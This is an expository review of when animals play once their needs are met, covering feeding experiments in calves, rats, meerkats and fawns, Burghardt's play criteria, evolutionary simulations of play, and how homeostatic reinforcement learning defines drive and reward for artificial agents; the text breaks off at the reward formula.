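# Play under satiated needs in homeostatic artificial agents

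## Play, satiation and agents with internal needs

Play is common among young mammals and birds, and biologists have also recorded it in some reptiles, fish, octopuses and insects. Animals play mostly when they are fed, healthy and safe, and they tend to stop when food is scarce or they are in danger. Researchers have built artificial agents, including simulated creatures and physical robots, with something like needs, in that each agent has to keep internal quantities such as energy or temperature near a target level. Researchers have not settled what such an agent does once all these quantities are near their targets, whether any of that activity counts as play, or whether play in a machine would be a reason to think that the machine feels good.

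Hendricks, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Calves fed more milk prioritise play over feeding in a hole-board test*, let dairy calves one at a time into a straw-bedded arena with fifteen buckets on its walls, four of which held milk. Calves on the standard ration of 6 litres a day concentrated on finding the milk. Calves allowed up to 12 litres ran, jumped and bucked more, and over successive trials they fell behind at finding it. Every calf had gone sixteen hours without a feed, and the playful ones drank most or all of their morning meal straight after the test, so "well fed" here describes their ration over some weeks rather than how full they were when they played.

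A robot with a charged battery, cool motors and no job to do might stop beside its charger, wander round the room, or push a ball back and forth. A good part of the difficulty in comparing it with the calf is that a programmer can produce any of these behaviours with a few lines of code, whereas nobody programmed the calf to run.

### What counts as play

In *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, the ethologist Gordon Burghardt (2010) calls a behaviour play only if it meets each of five criteria in at least one respect.

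1. The behaviour is not fully functional where it occurs, so that some part of it contributes nothing to current survival. A young Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington grabbed old shoes and shook them as a dog would, and made no attempt to eat them.
2. It is spontaneous, voluntary, pleasurable, rewarding or "autotelic", which means done for its own sake. Held and Špinka (2011), in *Animal play and animal welfare*, describe rats that learned a maze when the prize was a playful companion, and that preferred this companion to a friendly one that did not play.
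3. It differs from the serious version in form or timing, by being incomplete, exaggerated, awkward or early. Female paper wasps have short play fights in the months before they compete in earnest for territories.
4. The animal repeats it in a similar but not rigid form. A large turtle at the same zoo banged a basketball around its tank for many years.
5. The animal starts it when it is adequately fed, healthy and free from stress, with no strong pull towards foraging, mating or escape. Rats play less when they can smell a cat.

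The wording about reward lists alternatives, and a behaviour needs to meet only one of them. It can qualify by being reinforcing, meaning that the animal comes to repeat it, whether or not the animal enjoys it. Burghardt deliberately does not require fun or excitement, because they are hard to establish in a turtle or a fish, and they are at least as hard to establish in software. Researchers can therefore use the criteria to ask whether a program plays without first deciding whether it feels anything.

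They also guard against observer bias. Young cockroaches compete using the movements of a serious fight, but without its usual results. Researchers declined to call this play, but Pellis and Pellis (2017) point out in *Play Behavior* that nearly everyone would call it play if two puppies did it. The more an animal resembles a human, the more readily people see play in it. The same bias will make people more likely to see play in a robot with large eyes and a mobile face than in a dot moving about a simulated grid.

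The criteria do not decide every case. Pellis and Pellis note that a species may barely satisfy them or far exceed them, and that play among adults can bring immediate benefits, which makes "not fully functional" awkward to apply. The same problem arises with learning agents, because an agent that learns about objects by fiddling with them benefits from doing so.

The state in which play starts is usually called the relaxed field. Held and Špinka define it as the absence of immediate threats to the animal's fitness. Burghardt also requires that nothing else the animal strongly wants to do is competing for its time. Captive adult wolves play less while they are feeding than afterwards, and less in the mating season than outside it, though neither food nor a mate is a threat. By Burghardt's definition, a full battery is not enough to put a robot in a relaxed field, because an unfinished delivery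 would still compete for its time.

Held and Špinka report a distinction by the animal welfare scientists David Fraser and Ian Duncan that helps to explain why play is so easily displaced. An animal flees a predator because the benefit of fleeing is very large, which Fraser and Duncan call a need situation. It plays because its other needs are satisfied for the moment and it has little to lose by playing, which they call an opportunity situation.

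However, play does not require a completely relaxed field. Burghardt accepts that mild stress, including boredom and lack of company, can encourage play, and captive bonobos play more just before feeding, when the group is tense. Severe stress suppresses play much more reliably than perfect comfort produces it.

### Surplus resource theory

A relaxed field is a condition for play but does not explain it. The leading explanation in the nineteenth century, proposed by Friedrich Schiller and developed by Herbert Spencer, was that play discharges a well-fed animal's surplus energy. In *The Play of Animals*, Karl Groos (1898) called this the most influential theory of play but argued that it explained less than people supposed. He held that play lets animals practise and perfect their instincts.

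Burghardt's surplus resource theory broadens the idea of a surplus. He developed it by considering reptiles, which play rather little. Most young reptiles have no parents to feed and protect them, so they have little time for anything that does not serve an immediate need. Their metabolic rate averages about a tenth of a typical mammal's, which makes long bouts of vigorous activity difficult, and they have fewer kinds of movement. Yet some of them do play. By comparing animals that play with animals that do not, Burghardt concluded that play requires more energy, time and safety, better health, and a richer repertoire of behaviour than survival demands. Weather, terrain and the availability of playmates also matter.

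Burghardt's theory is more useful than the older one for thinking about machines. A robot with a full battery and only two possible movements has plenty of surplus energy but almost no surplus behaviour, so on his account we should not expect it to play much.

Burghardt (2006), in *The Genesis of Animal Play*, also holds that play is not always beneficial or adaptive, and he sorts it into three kinds according to what it does for the player. Primary play is a by-product of surplus. It grows out of boredom, excess metabolic energy, immature behaviour or a low threshold for acting, and it need have no lasting effect, good or bad. Secondary play maintains abilities that the animal already has, as exercise keeps the heart and joints in condition. Tertiary play builds new ones, and Burghardt's example is an infant learning to walk. He regards the three as stretches of a continuum, and he concedes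 that nobody yet knows which play in which species belongs where. (The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp used "primary", "secondary" and "tertiary process" for something else, namely levels of emotion and thought in the brain.)

The kinds of play may also be steps in an evolutionary history. Where food is plentiful and youth is long and protected, primary play may appear and persist even if it does nothing for the animal. If some part of it happens to help, natural selection can then act on that part. Pellis and Pellis find a similar sequence among mice, rats and their relatives. Some species do not play-fight. In others, one animal attacks and its partner either does not defend itself or only dodges. In still others the partners wrestle, and in the most elaborate cases they counterattack and swap roles. The simplest forms seem to need no new brain mechanisms and show little sign of benefit, while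 the most complex involve the cortex and appear to improve general cognitive and social skills. Because the comparison is between living species, it supports the order of the steps better than it supports any explanation of what caused them.

In *To play or not to play?*, Auerbach, Kanarek and colleagues (2015) modelled how solitary play might begin. Their simulated animals forage when their energy falls below a threshold, and a mutant strategy adds play. Such models could also explore an extension of the theory that Brian Sutton-Smith describes in his foreword to *The Genesis of Animal Play*. He writes that play creates surplus resources as well as originating from them, since what an animal gains in play is available to it later.

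Not all artificial agents can show all three kinds of play. Tertiary play requires an agent that can still learn, and secondary play requires abilities that decay without use. An agent whose program no longer changes and whose skills never fade could show primary play at most. The biology of play also remains unsettled enough that a clear verdict on a machine would be surprising. In *Animal play and evolution*, Burghardt, Pellis and colleagues (2024) still describe play as an enigmatic class of phenomena.

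### Internal variables, set points and drive

A need in a machine begins with an internal variable, a number that describes the machine's own condition, such as a robot's battery charge. The position of the charger is part of the outside world, and the robot can usually raise its charge only by acting on that world, in this case by driving to the charger and plugging in.

The set point is the target value of the variable. Suppose that the battery lasts longest at 80 per cent charge, so the designer chooses 80 as the set point. At 50 per cent, the robot is 30 points below it. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, call such a deviation a need. They use the psychologist Clark Hull's term drive for what turns the need into motivation. In a working agent, the drive is a number that is lowest at the set point and grows with distance from it. In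 the simplest version, the drive equals this distance, so the robot at 50 per cent has a drive of 30. Satiation is the state in which the charge is at or close to 80 and the drive is close to zero.

Most of the interesting agents have more than one internal variable, and the drive combines all the deviations. A robot with an ideal battery charge but an overheating motor is not satiated. Whether an agent counts as satiated can also depend on which variables are chosen, as with the calves, whose stomachs were empty although their longer-term nutrition was good. A robot with a single battery reading has no such distinction between recent intake and longer-term nutrition.

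A thermostat also has a set point, but it responds in one fixed way and never learns a better one. A reinforcement learning program, by contrast, tries out actions, receives a number called the reward after each, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the highest total reward over time. A designer usually decides what earns a reward, such as scoring points in a game. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead tied reward to the fulfilment of physiological needs. In the resulting method, homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next. If the robot charges from 50 to 60 per cent, its drive falls from 30 to 20 and it receives a reward of 10. If it goes on charging from 80 to 90, its drive rises and it receives a reward of −10. Yoshida and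 colleagues likewise note that eating brings a negative reward to an agent already at or past its optimum.

"Reward" in this sense is a quantity in a learning rule. The word suggests enjoyment, but the definition contains none.

### Activity, play and pleasure

Inferring that a lively robot with a full battery is happy requires answering yes to three separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

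The simplest question is whether a satiated agent is active at all. A thermostat in a room at the right temperature does nothing, and there is no reason in principle why a more elaborate device should do otherwise. Researchers can answer this by recording what the agent does while its drive is near zero.

Burghardt's criteria determine whether the activity is play, and plenty of activity will fail them. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that hears a bell before each spell of cold. After some training, it shivers at the bell while its temperature is still at the set point, so it is already warmed when the cold arrives. This shivering is entirely functional and therefore not play, although an observer who saw only the drive would see a satiated agent doing something vigorous for no evident reason. Many learning programs also take some of their actions at random during training,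 regardless of their needs, and random movement is not play either.

If an agent does play, the remaining question is whether its play is evidence of positive affect, a felt state such as pleasure or joy. Held and Špinka treat this as a separate claim even for animals, asking first whether play indicates that threats are absent and then whether pleasure accompanies it. Rats will work for a chance to play, which shows that they want it in the sense used by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who separates the motivation to get a reward from the pleasure of having it. *The Neurobiology of Behavior and Its Applicability for Animal Welfare* describes further evidence for mammals, including the brain circuits for play and the high-pitched calls of tickled rats.

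Satiation does not by itself imply pleasure. In the classical theory of drives, as *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) summarises it, an animal's affective state becomes more negative the further a variable strays from its set point. At the set point that discomfort is gone, but nothing in the theory implies that anything pleasant replaces it. Pleasure and satiation can also occur separately in ordinary experience. A hungry person enjoys the first mouthfuls of dinner long before the hunger has gone, and an hour later may be full and bored. Burghardt lists boredom among the sources of primary play, so an animal may well begin to play when it is satiated but in a mildly unpleasant state.

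## Calves, rats and other animals: how hunger changes play

Dairy farms commonly give young calves about 6 litres of milk a day. Calves that can drink as much as they like take roughly 10 to 13 litres, according to St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues (2026) in *Milk allowance affects play responsiveness in calves*, so a calf on the standard ration is probably hungry for much of the day. Researchers can therefore study how hunger affects play by giving some calves extra milk, without feeding any calf less than farms usually do.

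### Milk rations in calves

Most of the earlier experiments that St John Wallis and colleagues review found that calves given less milk played less. In one, three-week-old calves on 6 litres a day ran about their home pens less than calves on 12 litres, and the amount of running correlated with energy intake. In another, the better-fed calves played more, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters put them back on the standard ration. The extra milk is therefore unlikely to have increased play only by making the calves bigger and stronger, since they would not have become smaller when their ration was cut. In one experiment, however, six-week-old calves on three-quarters of the standard allowance jumped and ran more than calves on the full allowance.

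In their own experiment, St John Wallis and colleagues used 22 calves that lived in pairs in small hutches. One calf in each pair got 6 litres a day, while the other could have up to 12 and drank about 9.5 on average. A week later, when the calves were around 17 days old, each pair spent fifteen minutes in a straw-bedded arena, and the next day each calf went in alone. Observers who did not know each calf's diet scored the videos.

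Diet made no significant difference to how much the calves ran, bucked or kicked in either test. But calves on 6 litres joined in about 20 percentage points fewer of the runs their partner started than calves on the larger ration did. This was one of seven measures, and there were only 11 calves on each diet, so the result needs repeating. It would still be significant (p = 0.005) after the usual correction for seven comparisons.

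The researchers suspect that the hutches hid any effect on running. The calves had almost no room to run there, so all of them may have arrived in the arena with a strong urge to run, however much they had drunk. On this account, hunger raises the threshold for play. A large open space is still enough to make a hungry calf run, but seeing another calf run is often not enough. They add that the comparison cannot show whether the hungry calves felt worse than normal or the well-fed ones felt better, because nobody knows which ration, if either, leaves a calf in a neutral mood.

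The difference may also be missing because every well-fed calf in that experiment lived with a hungry one, and an earlier study suggests that such company suppresses play. Größbacher, Lawrence and colleagues (2020), in *Negative play contagion in calves*, housed 72 calves in groups of three. In some groups, all three stayed on 6 litres a day. In others, all three went up to 9 litres in their fourth week and 12 in their sixth. In the mixed groups, two calves got the larger ration and one stayed on 6 litres. Motion sensors on the calves' hind legs recorded them for 18 hours a day, on two days at four weeks of age and two at eight weeks.

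Größbacher and colleagues expected the well-fed calves in the mixed groups to draw the hungry one into playing more. Instead, the hungry calf seems to have held the others back. Where all three calves were well fed, they played for an average of 15.2 minutes per 18 hours, against 11.4 minutes where all three were on the low ration. The well-fed calves in the mixed groups played for only 12.3 minutes, which was not significantly more than the low-fed calves managed. (The sensors overestimate the total amount of play, but they capture the differences between calves.)

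It was mainly these calves' solitary play that fell. The time they spent playing simultaneously with another calf hardly changed, which suggests that the lack of a lively playmate was not the cause. Größbacher and colleagues think that the hungry calf's bad mood may have spread to its companions, but theirs was the first study to find this effect, and they ask for further studies to confirm it. If the effect is real, whether a calf is in a relaxed field depends on the condition of its companions as well as its own hunger. Tests of artificial agents in groups would have to allow for the same possibility.

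### Food shortage and extra food in other mammals

Siviy (2010), in *Play and Adversity*, describes an experiment in which young rats virtually stopped playing after 24 hours without food. After being allowed to eat for twenty minutes, they immediately played as much as before. Held and Špinka report a smaller effect of hunger in the same experiment, a three-fold fall in pinning, in which one rat stands over another that is lying on its back. One short meal can hardly have rebuilt the reserves that a growing rat uses up in a day, so the rats probably played less because they were hungry, not because they were too weak.

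The effect in wild meerkats was much slower. Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues (2002), in *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats*, gave some animals extra food for several weeks, and they played more than twice as often as meerkats that received none. Among pups, weight gain over six weeks predicted how much they played, but weight gain on a particular day did not predict play afterwards. A single extra feed did have a brief effect, which Größbacher and colleagues describe as an hour of doubled play and less begging for food.

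These results are compatible if hunger and bodily condition affect play separately, hunger over minutes or hours and bodily condition over weeks. That would also help explain why the generously fed calves that Hendricks and colleagues tested were so playful on empty stomachs.

A hungry animal might play less because it is saving energy or because it is busy looking for food. Sharpe and colleagues favour the energy explanation for the meerkats, since they found that the extra play did not come simply from having more free time. The evidence from deer is more mixed. In *Play Behavior: Persistence, Decrease, and Energetic Compensation During Food Shortage in Deer Fawns*, Müller-Schwarze, Stagge and Müller-Schwarze (1982) cut the milk of white-tailed fawns by 33 per cent. The fawns played 35 per cent less and grazed 62 per cent more. Together with a small fall in general activity, these changes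 made up almost all of the lost energy. But Größbacher and colleagues cite an estimate that play accounts for only about 0.9 per cent of a fawn's energy intake, so cutting it by a third saves about 0.3 per cent of intake. Nearly all of the compensation must have come from elsewhere, chiefly the grazing. For these fawns, the time spent playing may have mattered more than the energy.

Extra food also increased play among wild ground squirrels. In *Endocrine and Energetic Mediation of Play Behavior in Free-Living Belding's Ground Squirrels*, Batterbee, Nunes and colleagues (1999) gave extra food to some litters and not others, and both males and females in the fed litters played more. The extra food did not change the timing of play, which peaked around weaning and then declined in every group. Siviy reports that squirrel monkeys played far less when experimenters made their food harder to obtain,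 although this took up the monkeys' time as well as leaving them hungrier.

All of these are experiments in which the researchers controlled the food. Observational studies mostly find the same effect, but their results are easier to explain in other ways. Held and Špinka cite a 17-fold drop in play among free-living rhesus monkeys during a 22-day food shortage. This is the largest effect in this literature, but there was no comparison group, and a colony short of food may also fight more or spread out to search for it. In *Play behavior and motor development in juvenile Belding's ground squirrels*, heavier youngsters played more than lighter ones, perhaps because they had more energy to spare or perhaps because they were healthier. Siviy also mentions a study of 111 Kenyan schoolchildren in which those with better diets were more active in the playground, but these children were probably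 better off in other ways too.

### Play as a need of its own

Panksepp and Beatty (1980), in *Social deprivation and play in rats*, found that young rats played much more after a period without company and less after they had had plenty of it. They concluded that social play is regulated, rising after a shortage and falling after a glut, much as eating does. This pattern would not be expected if play only used up spare resources, because a rat kept from playing one day would then play the next day only as much as its food and safety allowed.

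This rebound is so dependable that researchers use it in their experiments. In *Effects of Maternal Deprivation and Complex Housing on Rat Social Behavior*, the experimenters isolated the rats for 3 or 24 hours before the play tests to make them keener to play. The drawback of this practice is that much of what scientists know about play in rats comes from animals that had just been deprived of it.

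An isolated rat misses warmth, touch and the smell of other rats as well as play, so its burst of play when reunited might be a response to any of these losses. Held and Špinka describe an experiment that partly addressed this problem by putting a wire mesh between two young rats, which allowed social contact but prevented play. The rats still played more once the mesh was removed, so the rebound seems to be at least partly specific to play.

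The motive to play also needs little learning. In *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*, Ikemoto and Panksepp (1992) isolated some rats at fifteen days old, about when play begins, and later paired them with others raised the same way. These rats engaged in rough-and-tumble play as often as rats raised in company. They also more often touched their partners' backs, which is how rats invite play.

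Calves and piglets rebound too, but they provide weaker evidence of a need to play. Held and Špinka report that calves gallop and buck more after confinement, and that piglets from barren pens play more than piglets from enriched ones when both get access to a new space. Confinement also prevents exercise, so a calf may need exercise rather than play. The old surplus-energy theory can explain the galloping equally well, because the confined calf has had no chance to use its energy.

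"Need" can also mean something that an animal must have to develop normally, whether or not it feels an urge for it. Some evidence suggests that play is a need in this sense too, at least for male rats. In *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*, males that went without play for as little as two weeks when young mounted females less often as adults. Lack of play appeared to be responsible, because males deprived only of play showed the same deficit as males kept in isolation. Females showed no comparable lasting effects. In *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor*, St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues (2025) describe another study in which isolated young rats grew up less able to adapt when the rules of a task changed, and an hour of play a day partly prevented this.

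Biologists can leave open whether play is a need or a way to use surplus, and in rats it may well be both. A low-priority need to play would give way to hunger and build up when the rat could not play. The designer of a homeostatic agent has to decide whether play is a need, because specifying the agent's internal variables means either including one for play or leaving it out.

If the robot regulates only its battery charge and motor temperature, and not play, then keeping it from playing does not change its drive. Locking it in a cupboard for a day, with its battery charged and its motors cool, should therefore not make it play more when it comes out. Any play would occur when its drive is near zero, so something other than drive reduction would have to produce it.

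Suppose the designer adds a play reserve, which drains over time and is refilled by playing. After a day in the cupboard, the reserve is low and the drive to play is high. Under homeostatic reinforcement learning, playing earns the robot a reward until the reserve reaches its set point. This robot would show a rebound, as rats do. But it would not be satiated when it began to play, because one of its variables would be well below target. "Play under satiated needs" would have to mean play when all the *other* needs are satisfied. The robot's play also would not support surplus resource theory, because the designer would have built in the motive directly.

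### When play rises under stress

Some animals play more when conditions get worse, and the best-studied case is the domestic cat. In *Play in the domestic cat is enhanced by rationing of the mother* (Bateson, Mendl and Feaver, 1990), eight cats each raised one litter on unlimited food and another on about 80 per cent of what the family would be expected to eat. Kittens in the rationed litters pawed, patted and bit objects more, but their play with one another did not change significantly and they were not more active in general. The less available a rationed mother was to her kittens in their first 18 days, the more they played with objects at ten to twelve weeks.

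The kittens were probably not very hungry, so this result may not contradict those from calves and deer. They weighed about the same as the kittens on unlimited food, and Bateson and colleagues describe them as well buffered from the effects of the rationing. The main change was in their mother's behaviour. According to Held and Špinka, Bateson's explanation is that a mother who withdraws her care early is a sign of hard times, in which kittens will have to fend for themselves sooner. They would then benefit from playing more while they still have food, siblings and some protection. Held and Špinka mention a similar rise in play among year-old rhesus monkeys whose mothers have just had another baby. An artificial agent that responds only to the current state of its internal variables could not reproduce this, because the kittens seem to respond to a clue about the future.

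In other species, play may help ease social tension. Held and Špinka cite sifakas, a kind of lemur, which play more when an unfamiliar male is joining the group. Howler monkeys play most when they are feeding on fruit, which they compete for, and Jacob Dunn, who studied them, told Lab Manager that play seems to reduce the tension. The link between fruit and play is a correlation, and fruit may also give the monkeys more energy than leaves do. When food is short, wild chimpanzee mothers leave the larger group, and the researcher Kris Sabbi told Tufts Now (2024) that they then become their infants' main playmates. An observer who recorded only play between young chimpanzees would see it fall and could miss the play with mothers that replaced it.

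Cases like these lead Pellis and Pellis to criticise the last of Burghardt's five criteria, the relaxed field. If some stress can encourage play, somebody has to decide how much stress the criterion allows. They think the criterion is still usable, but that applying it requires detailed knowledge of the species and behaviour in question, which researchers often lack.

Siviy's work on fear shows how difficult the decision can be. When he put a piece of a cat's collar in the test chamber, young rats stopped playing, and they did not play there for up to seven days after he removed it. Rats that met the smell somewhere else started playing again much sooner. They played as much as they had before the scare, but they kept putting their heads out of a small shelter to check for danger. They were not relaxed in any ordinary sense, but few people would deny that they were playing.

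Part of this problem is easier to solve with a machine, because an experimenter can read an agent's drive directly when it starts to play, which nobody can do with a rat. The experimenter still has to choose the highest drive at which the agent counts as relaxed.

### The pattern an artificial agent would have to match

Most of the feeding experiments compared only two levels of food, so nobody has measured a full dose-response curve for play in a single species. Comparing species gives a rough one. Fawns with 33 per cent less milk played 35 per cent less. In Größbacher and colleagues' experiment, calves in the all-low groups got 43 per cent less milk over six weeks and played 25 per cent less than those in the all-high groups. Play fell by two-thirds or more in rats after a day without food, and by far more in the starving rhesus monkeys. Wild meerkats with extra food more than doubled their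 play, which suggests that their usual diet had been limiting it.

An agent that matched this pattern would play less as its deficit grew and almost stop when the deficit was severe. An agent that played only when its drive was exactly zero would not match it, nor would one that played at a constant rate until some emergency threshold. An experimenter would have to test the agent at several levels of deficit, because comparing only "full" and "empty" cannot distinguish a gradual decline from a switch.

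Rats went back to playing after one meal, while the meerkats' play depended on how well they had eaten over several weeks. To show both effects, an agent would need at least two internal variables, one that changes quickly, like stomach contents, and one that changes slowly, like body fat. It would also need some memory of danger to behave like Siviy's rats, which avoided playing in the chamber for days after the smell of cat had gone.

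Finally, play would have to fall by more than overall activity. The underfed fawns cut their play by 35 per cent but their overall activity by only 9 per cent. A robot that does everything more slowly when its battery is low will also push a ball less often, but that would show only that it was conserving power.

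## Simulated foragers that play when full

In 2015, Auerbach and colleagues published a model of how play might have begun among animals that gained nothing from it. Their simulated animals look for food when they are hungry. When they are not, they rest, and some also play. They inherit the tendency to play from a parent rather than learning it, and the simulation records whether the tendency spreads over many generations.

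The model appeared in a special issue of the journal *Adaptive Behavior*. This issue was the first systematic use of mathematical and computer models to study where play came from, according to *Special Collection Explores Origin and Evolution of Play* (2015), a news release from NIMBioS, the American institute that organised the work.

### The rules

The animals reproduce asexually, so each offspring is a copy of its parent apart from occasional mutations. Each animal reproduces once and then dies.

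1. The generation starts with a fresh supply of food.
2. An animal whose energy is below a threshold forages. Its chance of success depends on its skill and on how much food is left, and the food runs down as the generation goes on.
3. An animal whose energy is above the threshold rests, unless it carries the mutation for play. In that case it sometimes plays instead.
4. Playing uses energy, and an animal is more likely to die while playing than while resting. In the basic version, the player gets no direct benefit in return.
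5. Animals that have gathered enough energy reproduce, and the next generation starts with a new supply of food.

Two genes control play in this model, according to Schank, Burghardt and Pellis (2018), who compare it with one of their own in *Toward a Theory of the Evolution of Fair Play*. The first gene switches play on or off, and a mutation can flip it either way. The second sets how often the animal plays. Evolution can therefore change how many animals play independently of how much time they spend playing.

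These animals have one internal variable, energy, and count as satiated when it is above the threshold. They respond to their energy level in a fixed way and receive no reward.

### Why useless play spreads

Play that brought no benefit still spread until every animal in the population carried the gene for it. The animals spent only a small part of their time playing, but that time never fell to zero. Mallpress and Špinka (2023), in *The practicality of practice*, summarise this result as play emerging in a small proportion of the population, which is misleading because every animal carried the gene.

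A gene can become common without being useful. Schank and colleagues say that in their own model, if play has no effect and carries no risk, random mutation back and forth should bring the play gene to a frequency of about 50 per cent. In the 2015 model the gene's frequency rose well above that, even though playing made its carriers more likely to die, which suggests that something was favouring the players.

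Auerbach and colleagues suggest spite as the explanation, which in evolutionary biology means behaviour that harms the animal doing it but harms others more. An animal that plays burns energy, so its energy falls below the threshold sooner and it looks for food more often. This leaves less food for animals that have been resting.

Suppose, for illustration, that an animal spends 25 units of energy on play over its life and eats one extra meal, worth 20 units, as a result. It ends up 5 units worse off than if it had rested. If a particular non-player would otherwise have eaten that meal, it ends up 20 units worse off. Both animals lose energy, but the player is 15 units ahead of its rival, and natural selection depends on how animals do relative to one another.

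The result changes if many animals share the loss. If a hundred rivals each lose a hundredth of the meal, each is only 0.2 units worse off, and the player falls behind all of them. Spite therefore works best in small populations, or wherever a few players can noticeably reduce the food that each of their neighbours finds. Timing may also help the players, because an animal that gets hungry early forages while food is still plentiful. Giving every simulated animal a private food supply could test the explanation. Players could then harm only themselves, and play should become rare.

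Food has to be plentiful for useless play to spread, but it cannot be unlimited. When food is scarce, animals spend most of their time below the threshold and rarely play. If food never ran short, one animal's extra meal would not deprive the others. Schank and colleagues report that useless play could evolve and persist indefinitely when resources were ample, and that the players' extra eating lowered the survival of non-players where resources were limited.

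In the feeding experiments, wild meerkats that received extra food played more within weeks, with no change in their genes. Extra food can have a similar immediate effect in the model, because it keeps animals above the threshold for longer, but the main result is about whether an inherited tendency to play persists over generations.

### Why useful play collapses

Auerbach and colleagues also ran simulations in which playing improved an animal's ability to forage. Play then evolved quickly, and the animals spent more and more time playing. Eventually the population of players collapsed and play disappeared.

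The rules suggest why. Practice makes each animal better at finding food but does not create more food. Skilled foragers who are hungrier from playing can use up the supply before the generation ends. Schank and colleagues add that useful play became more variable as well as more common, which made it more prone to extinction. This kind of collapse could not happen in their own model because they capped the number of adults at a fixed level instead of letting the food supply limit it.

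Brian Sutton-Smith's idea that play creates surplus resources as well as using them is thus only half true in these simulations. Play helps an individual find food more easily, but it leaves the population with fewer resources.

Only useless play lasted, which is hard to reconcile with the many living species whose play seems to build skills. Predators, disease and other factors also limit real populations, and may keep them from eating all the food they can find. Auerbach and colleagues suggest that useless play could develop into useful play when resources expand. That would fit Burghardt's proposal that play begins as a by-product of surplus and acquires functions later.

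A later model gives a different account of how play starts. In *The evolution of two types of play*, Smaldino, Palagi and colleagues (2019) found that even simple play emerges only if its early benefits make up for what the animal could have gained by doing something else. Burghardt co-authored both this paper and the 2015 one. Satiation partly reconciles the two models, because an animal with nothing urgent to do gives up little by playing. But the players in the 2015 model also lose energy and risk death, and they get no direct benefit. The two results agree only if getting ahead of rivals by harming them counts as a benefit.

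### What the rules assume

The simulated animals play only when satiated because rule 3 makes any animal below the threshold forage, however strong its inherited tendency to play. The model therefore cannot be evidence that satiation leads to play. It takes that link from surplus resource theory and simulates what would happen if it were true.

The programmers could add a third gene that sets the energy level at which an animal starts to play, with starting values anywhere from starving to full. If the descendants evolved to play only when well fed, the link between play and satiation would be a result of the simulation rather than an assumption built into it.

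The rule also produces the wrong pattern of play. Evidence from fawns, calves and rats suggests that play declines as a food shortage worsens, but under the rule, a simulated animal just above the threshold plays as readily as one with energy to spare, and one just below it does not play at all.

The model also contains little that makes the activity count as play. The activity has no movements, so it cannot be an exaggerated or incomplete version of a serious behaviour. It uses energy, adds some risk and achieves nothing, and every simulation would have come out the same if the programmers had called it "pacing" or "getting lost". Nothing in the animals represents enjoyment either. Each has an energy level, some foraging skill and two genes for play, and whether it plays at a given moment depends on its energy and its inherited rate of playing.

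In these simulations, play spread to every member of the population and persisted, even though it took effort and neither helped the agents nor felt good to them. This counts against the argument that animals would not keep putting effort into something unless it either helped them or felt good. If evolved artificial agents do something pointless whenever they are full, that alone is no reason to suppose that they like it.

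### Models where satiated animals have a choice

Mallpress and Špinka built a model with no rule for when an animal should play. A young mammal repeatedly chooses between foraging, playing and resting, whatever its energy reserves. Its life lasts 200 steps, and for the first 50 its parent also feeds it. To have a chance of reproducing, it must finish with at least 150 units of energy out of a possible 300.

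With Mallpress and Špinka's standard settings, foraging uses 2 units and has a 70 per cent chance of bringing in 5, for an average net gain of 1.5. Resting uses 1 unit and playing uses 3. Both foraging and playing can improve a skill, but foraging usually does so more often, with an 80 per cent chance per step against 50 per cent for play. Play's advantage over foraging is safety, since they assume that a young animal can play in a protected place but must forage in the open.

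The model uses stochastic dynamic programming, which finds the best choice by working backwards from the last step, where it is easy to tell whether an animal has succeeded. One step earlier, the computer works out which of the three activities gives the best chance of success from every possible level of energy and skill. It uses those answers to solve the step before, and so on back to the beginning. The result is a table of the best activity in every situation.

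The answer depended on what the skill was for.

| What play improves | Reserves at which play is best | When the animals play |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping predators | Intermediate, while the parent is feeding the animal | All free time for the first 50 steps, then less, until about step 150 |
| Finding food | Low to intermediate | About 40 per cent of animals at any time in the first 30 steps, and almost none after weaning |
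| Reproducing, if only play teaches the skill | Fairly high | At least 20 per cent of animals at every step, rising to about 60 per cent near maturity |
| Reproducing, if foraging teaches it better | High | From about step 25 to about step 150 |

In the last two versions, well-fed animals play and hungry ones forage, much as surplus resource theory predicts. In the first version, hungry animals forage and moderately fed ones play, but the fullest animals rest. They already have nearly all the energy they will need, and if they played, they would have to risk predators by foraging to replace the energy they used. An unskilled animal in this version has a 0.5 per cent chance of being killed each time it forages, 25 times its risk when playing.

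In the food-finding version, the link between surplus and play is even less simple. Mallpress and Špinka use this version to represent a predator such as a wildcat, which starts life very bad at catching prey. Play makes up at least 5 per cent of the animal's choices only when each feed from the parent is worth between 1 and 3 units. Young that receive almost nothing are too short of energy to play, but young that receive very large feeds also play little. This is another reason to test artificial agents at several levels of deficit.

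These models also build in some satiation. Mallpress and Špinka describe each choice as what the animal does with its spare time, after it has slept, groomed and found enough food to meet its basic needs. The animal can still starve if its reserves run out, but it is choosing between extra food, extra rest and play. The models therefore show how play might vary with reserves when basic needs are mostly met, and are less informative about seriously deprived animals.

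Nicholas Grunloh and Marc Mangel used the same method in *State-dependent behavioral theory and the evolution of play* (2015), from the same special issue as the model of useless play. As Mallpress and Špinka describe it, the animal has to decide when to stop playing. Play takes time but builds skill, which fades, and the animal's eventual success depends on how much skill it has left. The state that matters is therefore skill, so the animal could stop playing because it had learned enough, whether or not it was hungry.

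In both models play is a form of practice, and neither explains why practice should be playful. Mallpress and Špinka acknowledge that the third activity in their model need not be play and could equally be deliberate training or exploring the neighbourhood. They suggest that real animals may play because varied, exaggerated movements prepare them for surprises better than drill does, but their simulated animals have no movements to vary.

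## Homeostatic reinforcement learning: what the reward tells a satiated agent to do

A homeostatic agent learns from reward instead of using a ready-made table of best choices like the one in Mallpress and Špinka's model. Its behavior when satiated therefore depends heavily on the reward formula.

### Drive and reward

Keramati and Gutkin describe the body as a list of internal variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose level and temperature, with set points s₁, s₂ and so on. They define the drive as

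D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

and the reward for an action as the fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

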